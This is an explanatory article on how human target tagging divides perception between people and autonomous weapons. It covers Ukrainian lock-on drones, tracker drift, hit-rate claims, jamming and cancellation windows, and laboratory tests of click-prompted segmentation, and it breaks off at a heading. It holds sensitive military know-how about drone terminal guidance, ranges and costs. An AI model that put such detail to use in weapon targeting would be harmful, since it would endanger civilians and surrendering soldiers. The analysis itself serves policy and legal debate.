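# Human tagging of targets and the perception of autonomous weapons

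## What a weapon must perceive and what a human tag supplies

In human tagging of targets, a person labels an object, a person or a place in sensor data or a database, stating what it is or that forces may attack it. A drone pilot tags a vehicle by marking it in live video, and the drone then follows it without further steering (a "lock-on"). An intelligence analyst tags a building by entering it on a target list, and a soldier tags a gun position by placing a symbol on a digital map that other units can see. Each does some of the looking that a weapon would otherwise have to do with its own sensors and software.

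Tagging bears on the debate over autonomous weapon systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A person firing a rifle does all the perceiving, while a weapon that finds its own targets does it alone after launch. Many guided weapons fall somewhere between, and a tag is one way to divide the perceiving between the person and the weapon.

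A human tag takes over more of the work in some parts of perception than in others, but "identify" is the usual word for all of them, which makes them hard to tell apart. The legal scholar Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found at least five senses of the word in the United Nations talks on these weapons. Delegates have used it to mean detecting an object with a sensor, confirming that an object is the one the weapon was sent to strike, matching an object against a stored description, writing that description before launch, and classifying an object as a lawful target. A weapon can do one of these well and another badly, so it helps to consider them separately.

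### From a few pixels to one particular vehicle

Detection means noticing that an object is present in the sensor data. From the air, the main obstacle is the size of objects in the image. In VisDrone, a widely used public benchmark of drone footage from Chinese cities, objects range from about 4 pixels for a distant pedestrian to more than 400 for a nearby bus, according to *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026). *EFSI-DETR* (2026), which presents a detector built for such footage, lists objects of a few pixels that barely contrast with their background among the cases the detector still misses. Where objects crowd together or hide one another, the same detector may overlook some and count others twice.

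Military scenes add snow, rain and trees. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from test sites in France and Norway. The footage was new and private, so none of the detectors could have trained on it. The testers put tanks, howitzers, armoured carriers and civilian cars and vans into one class, "vehicle", and the only other class was "person". Even though the detectors did not have to tell a tank from a van, the best one only approached an average precision of 30%. (Average precision is a score from 0 to 100% that falls with missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. It is not the share of alarms that were right.) All the detectors struggled with small objects seen from above. Extra training on VisDrone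 raised their scores on aerial views but lowered them on views from the ground. The detectors had learned from civilian pictures, so the result is weak evidence of what a manufacturer with its own library of military images can achieve. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such images remain crucial.

When a pilot marks a vehicle on a screen, the pilot has already detected it, so the software does not have to while the vehicle stays in view. If the vehicle passes behind a treeline, the software has to detect it again, but only in a small part of the picture. A tag from a database helps less, because it narrows the search to a place the vehicle may have left.

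Classification assigns a detected object to a type, such as truck or tank, and it can fail even when detection is easy. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, studied a detector trained on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, 24 of each type. Its accuracy dropped substantially on photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, although most were ground-level close-ups with the vehicle plainly visible. The types were hard to tell apart because six of the seven in the camouflage test share a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks, and the camouflage covered the details that distinguish them.

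The team then used image generators to add camouflage to the training photographs. Average precision rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but by only 4.4 for multi-spectral camouflage, even after additional tuning of the generator. The difficulty with unfamiliar appearances is therefore partly a gap in the training data, which developers can narrow for the disguises they foresee. Decoys are a different problem because a good decoy looks like the real target, so even a perfect classifier of appearance will misidentify it.

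If a person has tagged the object, the weapon does not need to classify it at the moment of the strike. Its software can follow the marked patch of image without determining whether the patch shows a tank. The person who marked it may have seen the same blurred picture and been fooled by the same decoy, but a person can also use other evidence, such as a radio report or having seen the vehicle fire ten minutes earlier.

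Without such a tag, the weapon needs a target profile, the stored description that it compares with its sensor readings. Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 illustrates the idea with landmines in the discussion paper *Target profiles* (2019). An anti-vehicle mine may have the profile "anything that presses down with more than 150 kilograms", and an anti-personnel mine "more than 10 kilograms". Neither profile exactly matches what the user means to hit. A profile based on the heat of vehicle engines would cover every civilian car nearby as well as enemy armour. Narrowing a profile excludes more unintended targets but also misses more intended ones. Better sensors reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

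Individuation, Sari's term, means confirming that a particular object is the one to attack. If two trucks of the same make stand side by side, one loaded with shells and the other with bread, no truck classifier can tell them apart. NATO doctrine therefore requires "positive identification" just before an attack, to establish that the object in view is the one headquarters approved. A tag contributes most to this task, because the person has picked out one object among others like it, often for reasons that do not show in the image. A weapon sent against a whole category, such as any self-propelled gun within an area, has an easier task, since it need only establish that the object belongs to the category.

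The last task is to keep track of the object. A track is the record a system keeps of one object's position and identity over time, and association is the judgment that something seen now is the same object as one seen or tagged before. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) notes that this is difficult for civilian drones because changes of scale make the same car look quite different from different heights, and buildings and other traffic sometimes hide it. In Sari's account, a weapon's track also keeps the individuation valid between picking the target and striking it. Norway's military manual, which Sari cites, requires forces that lose sight of a person to identify that person again.

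A tag does not make tracking easier once the weapon is on its own, and it makes tracking errors more serious, because the weapon now relies on the track to connect what the person knew to the right truck. If the track jumps to the next truck in the column, the label moves with it, and the software's records may not show the error.

### When a person makes the tag

People attach labels at very different times, and labeling a training photograph has little in common with marking live video. Annotators who draw boxes around tanks in training photographs identify a type of object. They never see the particular object a weapon will later meet, so a weapon whose only human labels are in its training data still perceives autonomously on the battlefield. A labeling mistake in the training data can recur in every weapon that runs the same model. Software can also do the annotation, as when Stein and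 colleagues had a detector draw the boxes on their generated pictures.

A tag in a target database refers to an individual object and is usually the most carefully considered kind of tag. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, analysts assemble a folder on the candidate, others check how reliable and recent the intelligence is, and a validation review considers whether an attack would be lawful before the target goes onto a list. The same review can place an object on a no-strike list, which is a protective tag. A weakness of this procedure, Sari notes, is that reviewers validate the target as the folder describes it and may do so days or weeks before anyone fires, so the most carefully considered tag can also be the oldest.

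Marking an object on live video reverses this. The information is seconds old, but the crew may have only seconds to judge it, and they know only what the camera shows and what other people tell them.

The remaining kind of tag is approval, in which the software detects and classifies an object and proposes it as a target, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. The person sees only what the software has flagged, so approval can remove false alarms but cannot recover a target that the software missed. Nor does it prompt the person to look for a school bus beside the target if the software failed to notice the bus. Approval is also vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Afterwards, approval is hard to tell apart from a person's own selection of a target, because an entry recording that the operator selected the target would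 read the same whether the operator had watched the vehicle for an hour or had pressed a button two seconds after a box appeared around it.

### Three ways to divide the work

Three arrangements combine these steps and tags differently. In human tagging, a person marks an individual object and the machine tracks it. In a shared world model, people and machines read and update a common record of objects and places, and a weapon takes its target from that record. In autonomous perception, the machine detects the target, classifies it and distinguishes it from other objects without a human tag.

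| Arrangement | Communications | Human attention | Machine ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tagging | A video link until the person has marked the object; for a tag loaded before launch, none in flight | Close attention to one object at a time, before the tag | Tracking and association; for a tag loaded before launch, also finding the object again |
| Shared world model | A network that keeps everyone's copy of the record up to date | Many people adding, correcting and deleting entries | Fixing positions accurately and matching new sightings to old entries |
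| Autonomous perception | None after launch, unless someone supervises | Before launch: labelling training images, writing the profile, choosing the area | Every step |

Unreliable communications are much of the reason armed forces move down the table. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the continuous link to an operator as the critical weakness of today's drones. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut the link, leaving most drones useless. A tag shortens the time the link must hold, because a drone that has locked on can finish its flight without the link.

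The other reason is labour. Bondar and Mande estimate that one strike by a first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies using the drone's camera, takes three to six people. They include the pilot, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. A shared record can spread some of that work over many contributors. Ukraine's battlefield software Delta collects reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilians, but someone must still notice when an entry is out of date.

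The paper is less clear about autonomous perception. It describes automatic target recognition as already routine in Ukraine but states that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to target selection by itself. A few pages later, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Both claims about fielded systems can be true only if "fully autonomous" covers fewer steps in the second than in the first, which is a good reason to ask which steps any such weapon performs.

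Policy documents instead classify weapons by a human's position relative to "the loop", which *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains as a general picture of a decision-making process. In the Congressional Research Service's summary of US policy, a human is in the loop when the weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The policy calls such weapons semi-autonomous and includes "fire and forget" missiles among them. A human is on the loop when the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can halt it. The human is out of the loop when no operator has either role.

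These terms describe who makes the final decision, not who perceives the target. A pilot who finds, recognises and marks a tank is in the loop. So is an operator who approves a box that software drew, even though the software did most of the perceiving. An on-the-loop weapon perceives autonomously, and its supervisor can veto its decisions.

The value of that veto depends on human attention. Ioana Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, reviewed research on people who oversee automated systems. They cannot stay alert indefinitely while nothing happens. The better and more reliable the automation, the less likely they are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when it fails, a pattern that specialists call the automation conundrum. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy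 group ARI, argues that under realistic conditions on-the-loop supervision becomes rubber-stamping. Puscas's evidence points the same way but doesn't fully support that claim, since most of the research concerns older forms of automation rather than autonomous weapons.

Puscas also cites a British defence ministry report, which suggested that interfaces keep operators alert by making them search for defined objects, because searching engages the mind more than watching does. A person who tags targets from live video is searching in this way, but someone who approves a stream of mostly correct suggestions is much closer to an idle supervisor.

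### Ten targets among a thousand objects

Some invented figures illustrate what a tag changes. Suppose a camera passes over 1,000 objects, including parked cars, sheds and farm machines, and 10 of them are valid targets. A classifier flags 90% of the valid targets and wrongly flags 5% of the other objects. It therefore flags 9 valid targets and about 50 other objects, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

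In general, if p is the proportion of valid targets among all the objects, s the proportion of valid targets that the classifier flags and f the proportion of other objects that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

When p is 0.01, most of the objects the classifier flags are false alarms. Raising s to 100% increases the share of flagged objects that are valid targets only from 15% to 17%, while cutting f from 5% to 1% increases it to 48%. Using the original classifier in an area where 10 objects in 100 are valid targets increases it to 67%, so a person who chooses the search area well can improve accuracy more than an engineer who improves the classifier's ability to find targets. Checking the next frame of video is of limited help, because a lorry that resembles a rocket launcher in one frame will probably resemble it in the next.

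With a person in the loop to approve the classifier's flags, the share of approved flags that are correct depends on how well that person rejects false alarms. If the reviewer keeps all 9 correct flags and rejects nine in ten of the false ones, about 5 false alarms remain and the share rises to 65%. If haste or misplaced trust lets half of the false alarms through, the share is 27%.

The task is simpler when a person has tagged one object, such as a truck in a column with four similar trucks close by. The weapon can ignore the other 995 objects and need only avoid confusing the tagged truck with its four neighbours. If the track has a 1% chance of slipping to each of them, the weapon ends up on the wrong truck about 4% of the time. In a military column the wrong truck may also be a valid target, but in city traffic it probably belongs to a civilian.

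But any mistake the person made carries over to the weapon. If people who tag under these conditions are right 95% of the time, the chance that the weapon strikes the tagged truck and that the truck was a valid target is 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%. A perfect tracker would raise that only to 95%. The person also had to search the same thousand objects, few of which were real targets, and if they only glanced at the classifier's flags, 95% is far too high an estimate. Tagging also yields fewer targets, since the classifier found nine and the person has tagged one.

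The label "valid target" combines two judgments, though the example treats it as a plain property of an object, like its colour. The first is whether the object is a tank, a question of fact that a sharper image can help to settle, and the second is the legal question of whether forces may attack it. Sari separates the two with the case of mobile rocket launchers, which are military objectives as a class, but that classification does not establish whether the shape on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. An object can also stop being a lawful target while its factual description stays correct. Sari cites an example from the British military manual, in which an enemy headquarters ceases to be a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. The building still matches its photograph in the target folder, so a weapon that compares the two will not detect the change in its legal status.

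## Ukrainian drones that fly to a target the pilot has locked

Ukrainian crews routinely tag targets on live video. One of their main weapons is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that explodes when the pilot flies it into the target. On many of these drones, the pilot no longer has to steer all the way to the target. Kateryna Bondar's CSIS paper *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes such an attack using the VGI-9 targeting system. The pilot flies to the area by live video and searches for a target, with an enlarged section of the picture in a corner of the screen. When an object comes into view, the pilot judges what it is and whether to attack it, then activates the lock. The onboard computer then steers the drone through its final descent. The pilot can still make small corrections if the radio link works,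 but if jamming has cut the link, the drone continues to the object by itself.

A reporter watched a test of a similar drone outside Kyiv for NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). An employee of the manufacturer, The Fourth Law, drove an old car along a dirt road. The pilot selected the car, saw a red flash on the monitor that confirmed the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

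In both cases a person detected the object, classified it and picked it out from others like it. The machine only had to keep track of it for the rest of the flight, which is usually a few hundred metres.

### Why pilots hand over the last stretch

A pilot is most likely to lose the radio link at the end of the flight. *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jakub Jajcay, 2025) describes a team that flew FPV drones by hand in the Donbas for six months in 2024 and 2025. Enemy jamming brought down 31% of the team's sorties. Ukrainian jammers that nobody had warned the team about brought down about 3% more, and interference from other drones at least another 3%. Even without jamming, the signal weakens as the drone descends, because hills and buildings come between it and a pilot who may be 10 kilometres away. Pilots sometimes coped by flying the drone higher, pointing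 it at the target and hoping that momentum would carry it there.

Many Russian jammers are portable sets that protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, according to CSIS. A pilot who locks the target from beyond that range can let the drone cross the jammed zone alone. The lock also avoids the signal lag, which Bondar's interviewees described as two to three seconds, enough time for a vehicle at 60 km/h to travel 33 to 50 metres. The drone's onboard computer reacts to the picture almost at once.

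### How a tracker follows a marked patch

Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* compares the lock to the focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. In the simplest version, the software stores the small patch of image around the pilot's mark. When the next frame arrives, it lays the stored patch over every position near the object's last location and calculates how well the pixels match. The position with the best score becomes the object's new location, the flight software turns the drone toward it, and the cycle starts again with the next frame. In symbols,

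new position = the x in W for which S(T, I(x)) is highest,

where T is the stored patch, W is the part of the new frame that the software searches, I(x) is the piece of that frame at position x, and S is a measure of similarity.

Following a locked target is easy because little changes between frames. At 30 frames per second, a truck driving at 60 km/h moves about 56 centimetres from one frame to the next, less than a tenth of its length. The light and the viewing angle hardly change either. The software compares the truck with how it looked a thirtieth of a second earlier, while a classifier has to recognise trucks in any season, from any angle and under any netting, and reject everything else in the picture. The publicly available detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested on military footage did poorly at this kind of recognition. A simple tracker would follow a haystack as readily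 as a truck, and it needs little enough computation to run on a cheap computer.

The software has to keep replacing the stored patch with a newer one, because the object becomes ten times as wide in the picture between 500 metres and 50 metres. Each replacement may include a little of the background. After enough of them, the patch can contain more hedge than truck, and the tracker will follow the hedge, a failure engineers call drift.

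Newer systems therefore combine matching with some recognition. In the module that The Fourth Law showed to CSIS, one algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told Kyiv Independent that the software can recognise a target as it passes through shadows or along a treeline, where a lock on a fixed set of pixels would fail. But recognition brings back some of the uncertainty that the human tag had removed. If a truck disappears behind trees and two trucks come out, a network trained on trucks will detect both, and the software then has to select the one the pilot marked.

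### How common it is, and at what range and price

Target locking spread quickly. According to CSIS, Ukraine started buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) found that neither side was yet using drones with machine learning at scale. After August 2025, the Kyiv Independent called AI "fairly standard issue" on FPV drones, mostly as the target lock. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on FPV drones and to 2026 on fixed-wing drones that hunt supply convoys far behind the front.

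Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, reports that Russia, like Ukraine, fields drones that lock on to a target and pursue it, though a person still chooses the target. Its evidence is informed impressions rather than counts. Oleksandra Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, says Ukraine used more than 200,000 FPV drones a month in 2025. At that scale, the lock could be common even if pilots still fly a great many drones by hand.

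Pilots of small attack drones usually lock the target from a few hundred metres away. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres. Litnarovych, in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, also describes the guided phase as the final several hundred metres. Longer ranges are possible in easier conditions. The news report *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* gives up to 2 kilometres, depending on the weather, for an interceptor that chases other drones through the air, where there is less background to confuse with the target. CSIS also gives a best case of 2 kilometres, with a combat average of 1 kilometre, but for software that recognises targets as well as following them.

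The camera is the main limit on range. A Ukrainian drone programmer told Euromaidan Press that whether a lock succeeds often depends on how many pixels the target fills. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and a picture 640 pixels wide, the picture covers a kilometre from side to side at a distance of 500 metres, and a truck seven metres long fills between four and five pixels. At 100 metres the truck fills about 22. Enlarging part of the picture on the screen makes the pixels bigger without adding detail. Better cameras help, but they are expensive, especially thermal ones.

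The lock is cheap. CSIS gives a price of $50 to $100 for The Fourth Law's module, including its camera and computer board, and Kyiv Independent gives roughly $70. Jajcay puts the materials for one hand-flown sortie at about $500, so the module adds 10 to 20% to that cost. Some manufacturers now build the guidance into drones that cost around $500 in total. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes one such drone, the Vyriy 15. The Fourth Law also has a night version with a thermal camera. In July, 24 Канал's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ* (2026) reported that this version had been newly codified, a step toward official procurement.

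### The hit-rate claims

The most widely repeated claim is that locking the target raises the share of drones that hit from about one in five to about four in five. The figures behind this claim come from very different sources.

| Reported by | Without a lock | With a lock | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviewees from the military and from companies, some of which sell such systems |
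| Kyiv Independent | 20% | 80% | Azhnyuk, who sells the system; preliminary results from one brigade |
| RBC-Ukraine | None given | 10 of 10 | Early tests of Azhnyuk's module |
| Litnarovych | Inexperienced pilots, no rate given | Up to four times as effective | Data cited by the British outlet Forces News |
| Jajcay | 43% | None | The pilot's own records; nothing to sell |

Azhnyuk has an obvious commercial interest. He founded both The Fourth Law and the camera maker Odd Systems, which merged in December 2026, as Stanislavova reported in *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (2026). His figure could still be accurate, but it comes from one brigade, and he called the results preliminary. The ten successful test launches are weaker evidence than they appear. A system that hits 74% of the time would hit ten out of ten in about one of every twenty such series, and early tests seldom reproduce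 the conditions of a busy front line.

Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the CSIS range, so it has broader support. Bondar, who published it, is wary of the industry's claims and told Kyiv Independent that AI "sounds really cool and sexy" to manufacturers with something to sell. CSIS adds that crews now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This fits the reported hit rates, since a crew needs an average of about seven drones per hit at 15% (1/0.15) and 1.3 at 75%. But the hit rates and the drone counts come from the same study, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

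The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline, and a hit rate of 43% cannot quadruple. If locking had saved every sortie that Jajcay's team lost to enemy jamming, and each had then hit its target, the rate would have risen to 74%, 1.7 times the original. In practice it would have saved fewer, because jamming also brings down drones before the pilot has found a target to lock. According to the Institute for the Study of War, one Ukrainian manufacturer described this problem in 2024, when Russian jammers stood along the front line rather than beside the targets.

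However, Jajcay's 43% leaves out missions that the team declined because of weather, faults or interference. Counting those lowers the rate to between 20% and 30%, close to Azhnyuk's starting point, though a lock would not help with fog or a drone that fails to take off. Interviewees also told CSIS that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50% without help, while most missions succeed only 10 to 15% of the time. Most likely, a lock improves weak pilots' results greatly and good pilots' results moderately, which would also explain the fourfold figure for novices.

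The sources also define success differently. Jajcay's team counted a hit only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and exploded. Users of the guided drones expect an impact within a "reasonable radius", according to CSIS, so a tank may survive with damage. A drone that follows a decoy to impact has still hit what its pilot marked. To learn how much the lock contributes, an army would have to give the same crews drones with and without it, in the same sectors and weeks, and check what the drones struck.

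### Failures after the lock

A drone can lose a target it has locked. In combat footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet, a larger attack drone with an early form of the lock, fixed on an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested the technology for almost two years still called it "raw". That manufacturer's drones had trouble following moving targets, and their cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. The Fourth Law's demonstration suggests that the technology has improved since then, although its target was a single car on a dirt road, which is about the easiest kind of moving target to follow.

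Slips are hard to eliminate because the tracker has to find the right patch in every frame. A soldier interviewed by Molloy put the speed of an attacking drone at 60 km/h, so 500 metres takes 30 seconds, or 900 frames at 30 frames per second. To finish on the right object 96% of the time, the tracker can go wrong in only about one frame in 22,000, if errors are equally likely in every frame. In practice, errors cluster when the target passes a similar vehicle, enters a shadow or disappears in smoke, so the same tracker may be almost perfect over an open field and poor in a village street.

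Smoke and cover are a harder problem than gradual drift because they briefly leave the software with nothing to match. It can continue along the expected path and look for the object when it should reappear, but the longer the gap, the larger the area it has to search and the more similar objects that area may contain. If the drone has no link to its pilot, the pilot can't identify the right one.

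If the pilot has misjudged the target, a better tracker makes the wrong strike more certain. Pilots often judge from low-resolution analogue video. When jammers reach farther, pilots have to lock from farther away, where the target fills even fewer pixels. The picture improves until impact, so the clearest view comes after the pilot has committed the drone, and nobody sees it if the video link has failed.

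The software cannot catch the mistake either. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the visual AI on Ukrainian drones can tell a tank from a person, but that the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

The judgment may also have been right when the pilot made it and wrong by the time of impact. If a civilian walks up to a locked truck, the civilian is outside the patch that the software is matching, so the score stays high and the drone flies on. If a locked soldier drops a rifle and raises both hands, the outline changes a little, but the tracker adjusts as it would if the soldier started to run. If the drone has lost its link, the pilot cannot see the gesture. Soldiers do surrender on a battlefield where they can see only drones. One Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS had seen no Ukrainian soldier until the moment of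 surrender.

### Can anyone still cancel?

While the control link holds, the pilot has some ways to stop the attack. The VGI-9 lets the pilot make small course changes, which might be enough to make the drone miss. The LITAVR interceptor offers more options because its operator can control the thrust or detonate the drone early. If the control link is lost, the pilot can no longer intervene, even if video still arrives.

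The CSIS study says that current practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but elsewhere it says that a locked drone "proceeds without a human in the loop" through jamming. It doesn't reconcile the two statements. Operators can override the drone only while they have a link to it, and the lock is meant to let the drone work without that link.

If the pilot locks a target at 500 metres and a jammer covers the last 200 to 300 metres, the pilot can still control a drone flying at 60 km/h for 12 to 18 seconds after the lock. For the next 12 to 18 seconds, no one can. During this uncontrolled period, a person on foot walks about 20 metres and a car at 50 km/h travels 170 to 250 metres, so either could enter a scene that was empty when the pilot last had control. If the pilot locks at 2 kilometres and loses the link immediately, the uncontrolled period lasts two minutes.

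Designers could make the drone break off when the object it is tracking no longer closely matches the locked target, which would prevent some strikes on debris piles. This would not protect a soldier who raises his hands, because the tracker may still be following him perfectly. To detect a surrender or a newly arrived civilian, the drone would need to interpret the scene around the target, which is much closer to the autonomous perception that the lock was meant to avoid.

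The interval may become much longer. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which an expensive reconnaissance drone, the V-BAT, photographed a parked civilian car from every side and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, the D4, which used them to find the car again. Light rain blurred the D4's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered and reached the car without anyone touching the controls. This method could extend the range of a lock to a hundred kilometres or more. The tag would then still refer to one particular car, but the person who chose it may have last seen it before the attack drone took off.

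### Keeping the person connected by cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control. They unwind a glass fibre as they fly, which carries the video and steering commands in place of a radio link. According to Molloy, a Ukrainian expert first documented Russian drones of this kind in March 2024. By January 2026 their usual range was 15 to 25 kilometres, with later reports of 40 to 50. They can fly down stairwells and into tunnels, where a radio signal would fail at once.

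The Institute for the Study of War found in 2025 that both armies turned to fibre-optic cable partly because target lock was not yet good enough. The two technologies serve the same purpose, and an army's choice between them also decides whether a person stays involved until impact. A pilot using a cable sees the target most clearly in the last seconds and can still steer away. But the drone can't easily circle or double back without tangling the cable, so a pilot who has doubts can abandon the attack more easily than take a second look.

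The cable also snags on trees, and its spool takes up weight that could go to explosives. One of Molloy's interviewees recalled that in the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, these drones had to fly so slowly that soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Jajcay reported in 2025 that a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one, and that several operators resisted using them. At those prices, a cable that kept a person in contact until impact added around $500 to the price of each drone, while a module that let the drone finish alone added $50 to $100. Commanders who buy drones by the hundred thousand have a strong reason to prefer the module.

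### Choosing a target and controlling the strike

The locked drone can be seen as a cheap version of a weapon that armed forces have used for decades. A pilot who fires one of the "fire and forget" missiles that US policy calls semi-autonomous selects one target and then has no further part in the attack. The drone pilot does the same, often from closer range. A mortar crew can't call back a bomb in flight either. On this view, the important human act is choosing the particular object, and the software only delivers the explosive to it. The Fourth Law's test chief took this position when he told NPR that humans select the target.

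The opposing view is that the person's role ends too early to count as control of the strike. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who leads a group working on AI governance, observes that under jamming this role often ends at lock-on, hundreds of metres from impact. Carey concludes that a person's control over each attack can no longer be the main safeguard, and would move the decisive human judgment to the earlier stage when commanders decide which weapons may operate where. Without calling the lock worthless, Carey argues that armies can't rely on a person to intervene after it, because jamming prevents this in exactly the places where they use the lock most.

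Whether the missile comparison holds depends a good deal on the target. A tank in an open field will almost certainly still be an enemy tank 30 seconds after the pilot locks it, so losing the link matters little. But a soldier on foot can surrender in two seconds, and a van in a town can pull up beside a bus. An important part of the decision to attack then depends on what happens after the lock, and a pilot without a link can't make it. Locking a target therefore gives the pilot much more control over an attack on armour than over an attack on people, which matters for the legal status of a locked target.

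The comparison also assumes that the weapon strikes the object the pilot chose, which is reasonable when the track never breaks. If the track breaks, the software may pick up a neighbouring vehicle, and the drone then strikes a target the pilot did not choose. Better recognition makes such errors rarer, but it also lets a drone continue after longer gaps in tracking, so more of its successful strikes depend on a choice the software made. Software that can find a truck again after a gap also needs little further development to find one that nobody has marked, a capability Ukrainian developers have begun to test.

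## Laboratory tests of human hints to vision systems

In a laboratory, researchers can measure what difference a human hint makes to a vision system, whereas a pilot in combat cannot repeat an attack without the target lock to compare the results. They give the system the same picture with a click on the object, with a written description or with no hint, and score each result against a correct answer. Most of these experiments come from civilian research, where the hint helps people edit videos or label wildlife footage. Two American groups have tried related ideas on rifles and on simulated battle scenes.

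### Clicks, boxes and words

Much of the civilian evidence concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a family of programs from Meta that outline objects pixel by pixel, a task researchers call segmentation. With SAM 2, the user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the program outlines the object and follows it through the rest of the video. SAM 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase naming a type of object and looks for all objects of that type. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) illustrates the change with an orchard, where SAM 2 outlines apples only after someone has pointed to them, while SAM 3 finds all the apples from a phrase.

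Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, tested clicks on 37 collections of images. They scored each outline by how well it matched the correct one:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them.

SAM 3 averaged 66.1% after one click, 81.3% after three and 85.1% after five. The previous version, SAM 2.1, scored 66.4%, 80.3% and 84.3%, so the newer version did no better with a single click. One click probably limits both versions because it is ambiguous. A click on a truck's door could mean the door, the cab or the whole truck, and two more clicks remove most of the ambiguity. A weapon can work with a less accurate outline, though, because a tracker that outlines only the cab will still steer toward the truck.

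For phrases the team built a separate benchmark, so its scores are not comparable with the click scores. The program receives a phrase such as "striped cat" and has to outline every match, or report that there is none. SAM 3 scored 54.1 out of 100, more than twice the best earlier system, and human annotators scored 72.8. The score is a product:

score = outline quality × correctness about whether the object is there at all.

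SAM 3 scored 65.9 on outlines and 0.82 on presence, compared with 77.0 and 0.94 for people. If it had matched people on presence but kept its own outlines, its combined score would have been about 62. Nearly half of its shortfall therefore came from errors in judging whether the object was in the picture, which a person who clicks on the object has already established.

Carion and colleagues also compared two kinds of hint, a word and a box drawn around one example. The scores below are average precision, measured only on pictures that contain the object.

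| Image collection | Word only | One box | Word and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 58.8 | 76.8 | 78.1 |
| LVIS | 54.7 | 76.0 | 78.4 |
| ODinW13 | 63.1 | 82.2 | 81.8 |

Giving the program one box raised its score by 18 to 21 points more than giving it the word, and adding the word to the box changed little. Some of that gain may be trivial because the testers took the box from the answer key. In a picture with two dogs, for example, the box could contain half the answer.

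In a further test, SAM 3 started from a phrase and then received corrections one at a time, each a box around an object it had missed or a false alarm. It used each correction to find or reject similar objects elsewhere in the picture. Three corrections raised the score by 21.6 points, but progress stalled after four because more examples do not repair a badly drawn outline. After three corrections, SAM 3 scored only 2 points higher than an idealised user who repaired objects one by one, without applying the corrections to similar objects.

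Three hints, whether clicks or boxes, therefore gave most of the benefit. An annotator at a desk can easily give three, but a pilot locking a target from a moving drone usually makes only one mark.

The "user" in these tests was also a program, which chose its corrections from the correct answers. It noticed every error and never marked the wrong object. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that any such test has to specify which errors the user notices, corrects or ignores. It cites RClicks, a project that collected real people's clicks to make the simulation more realistic. Carion and colleagues measured how much perfect hints help, which is an upper limit on how much hurried ones would.

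According to *Live Interactive Training for Video Segmentation* (2026), SAM 2 keeps a user's corrections in memory as context for the current video but learns nothing general from them. A user who corrects a mistake in one video may have to correct it again in the next.

### Telling one truck from another

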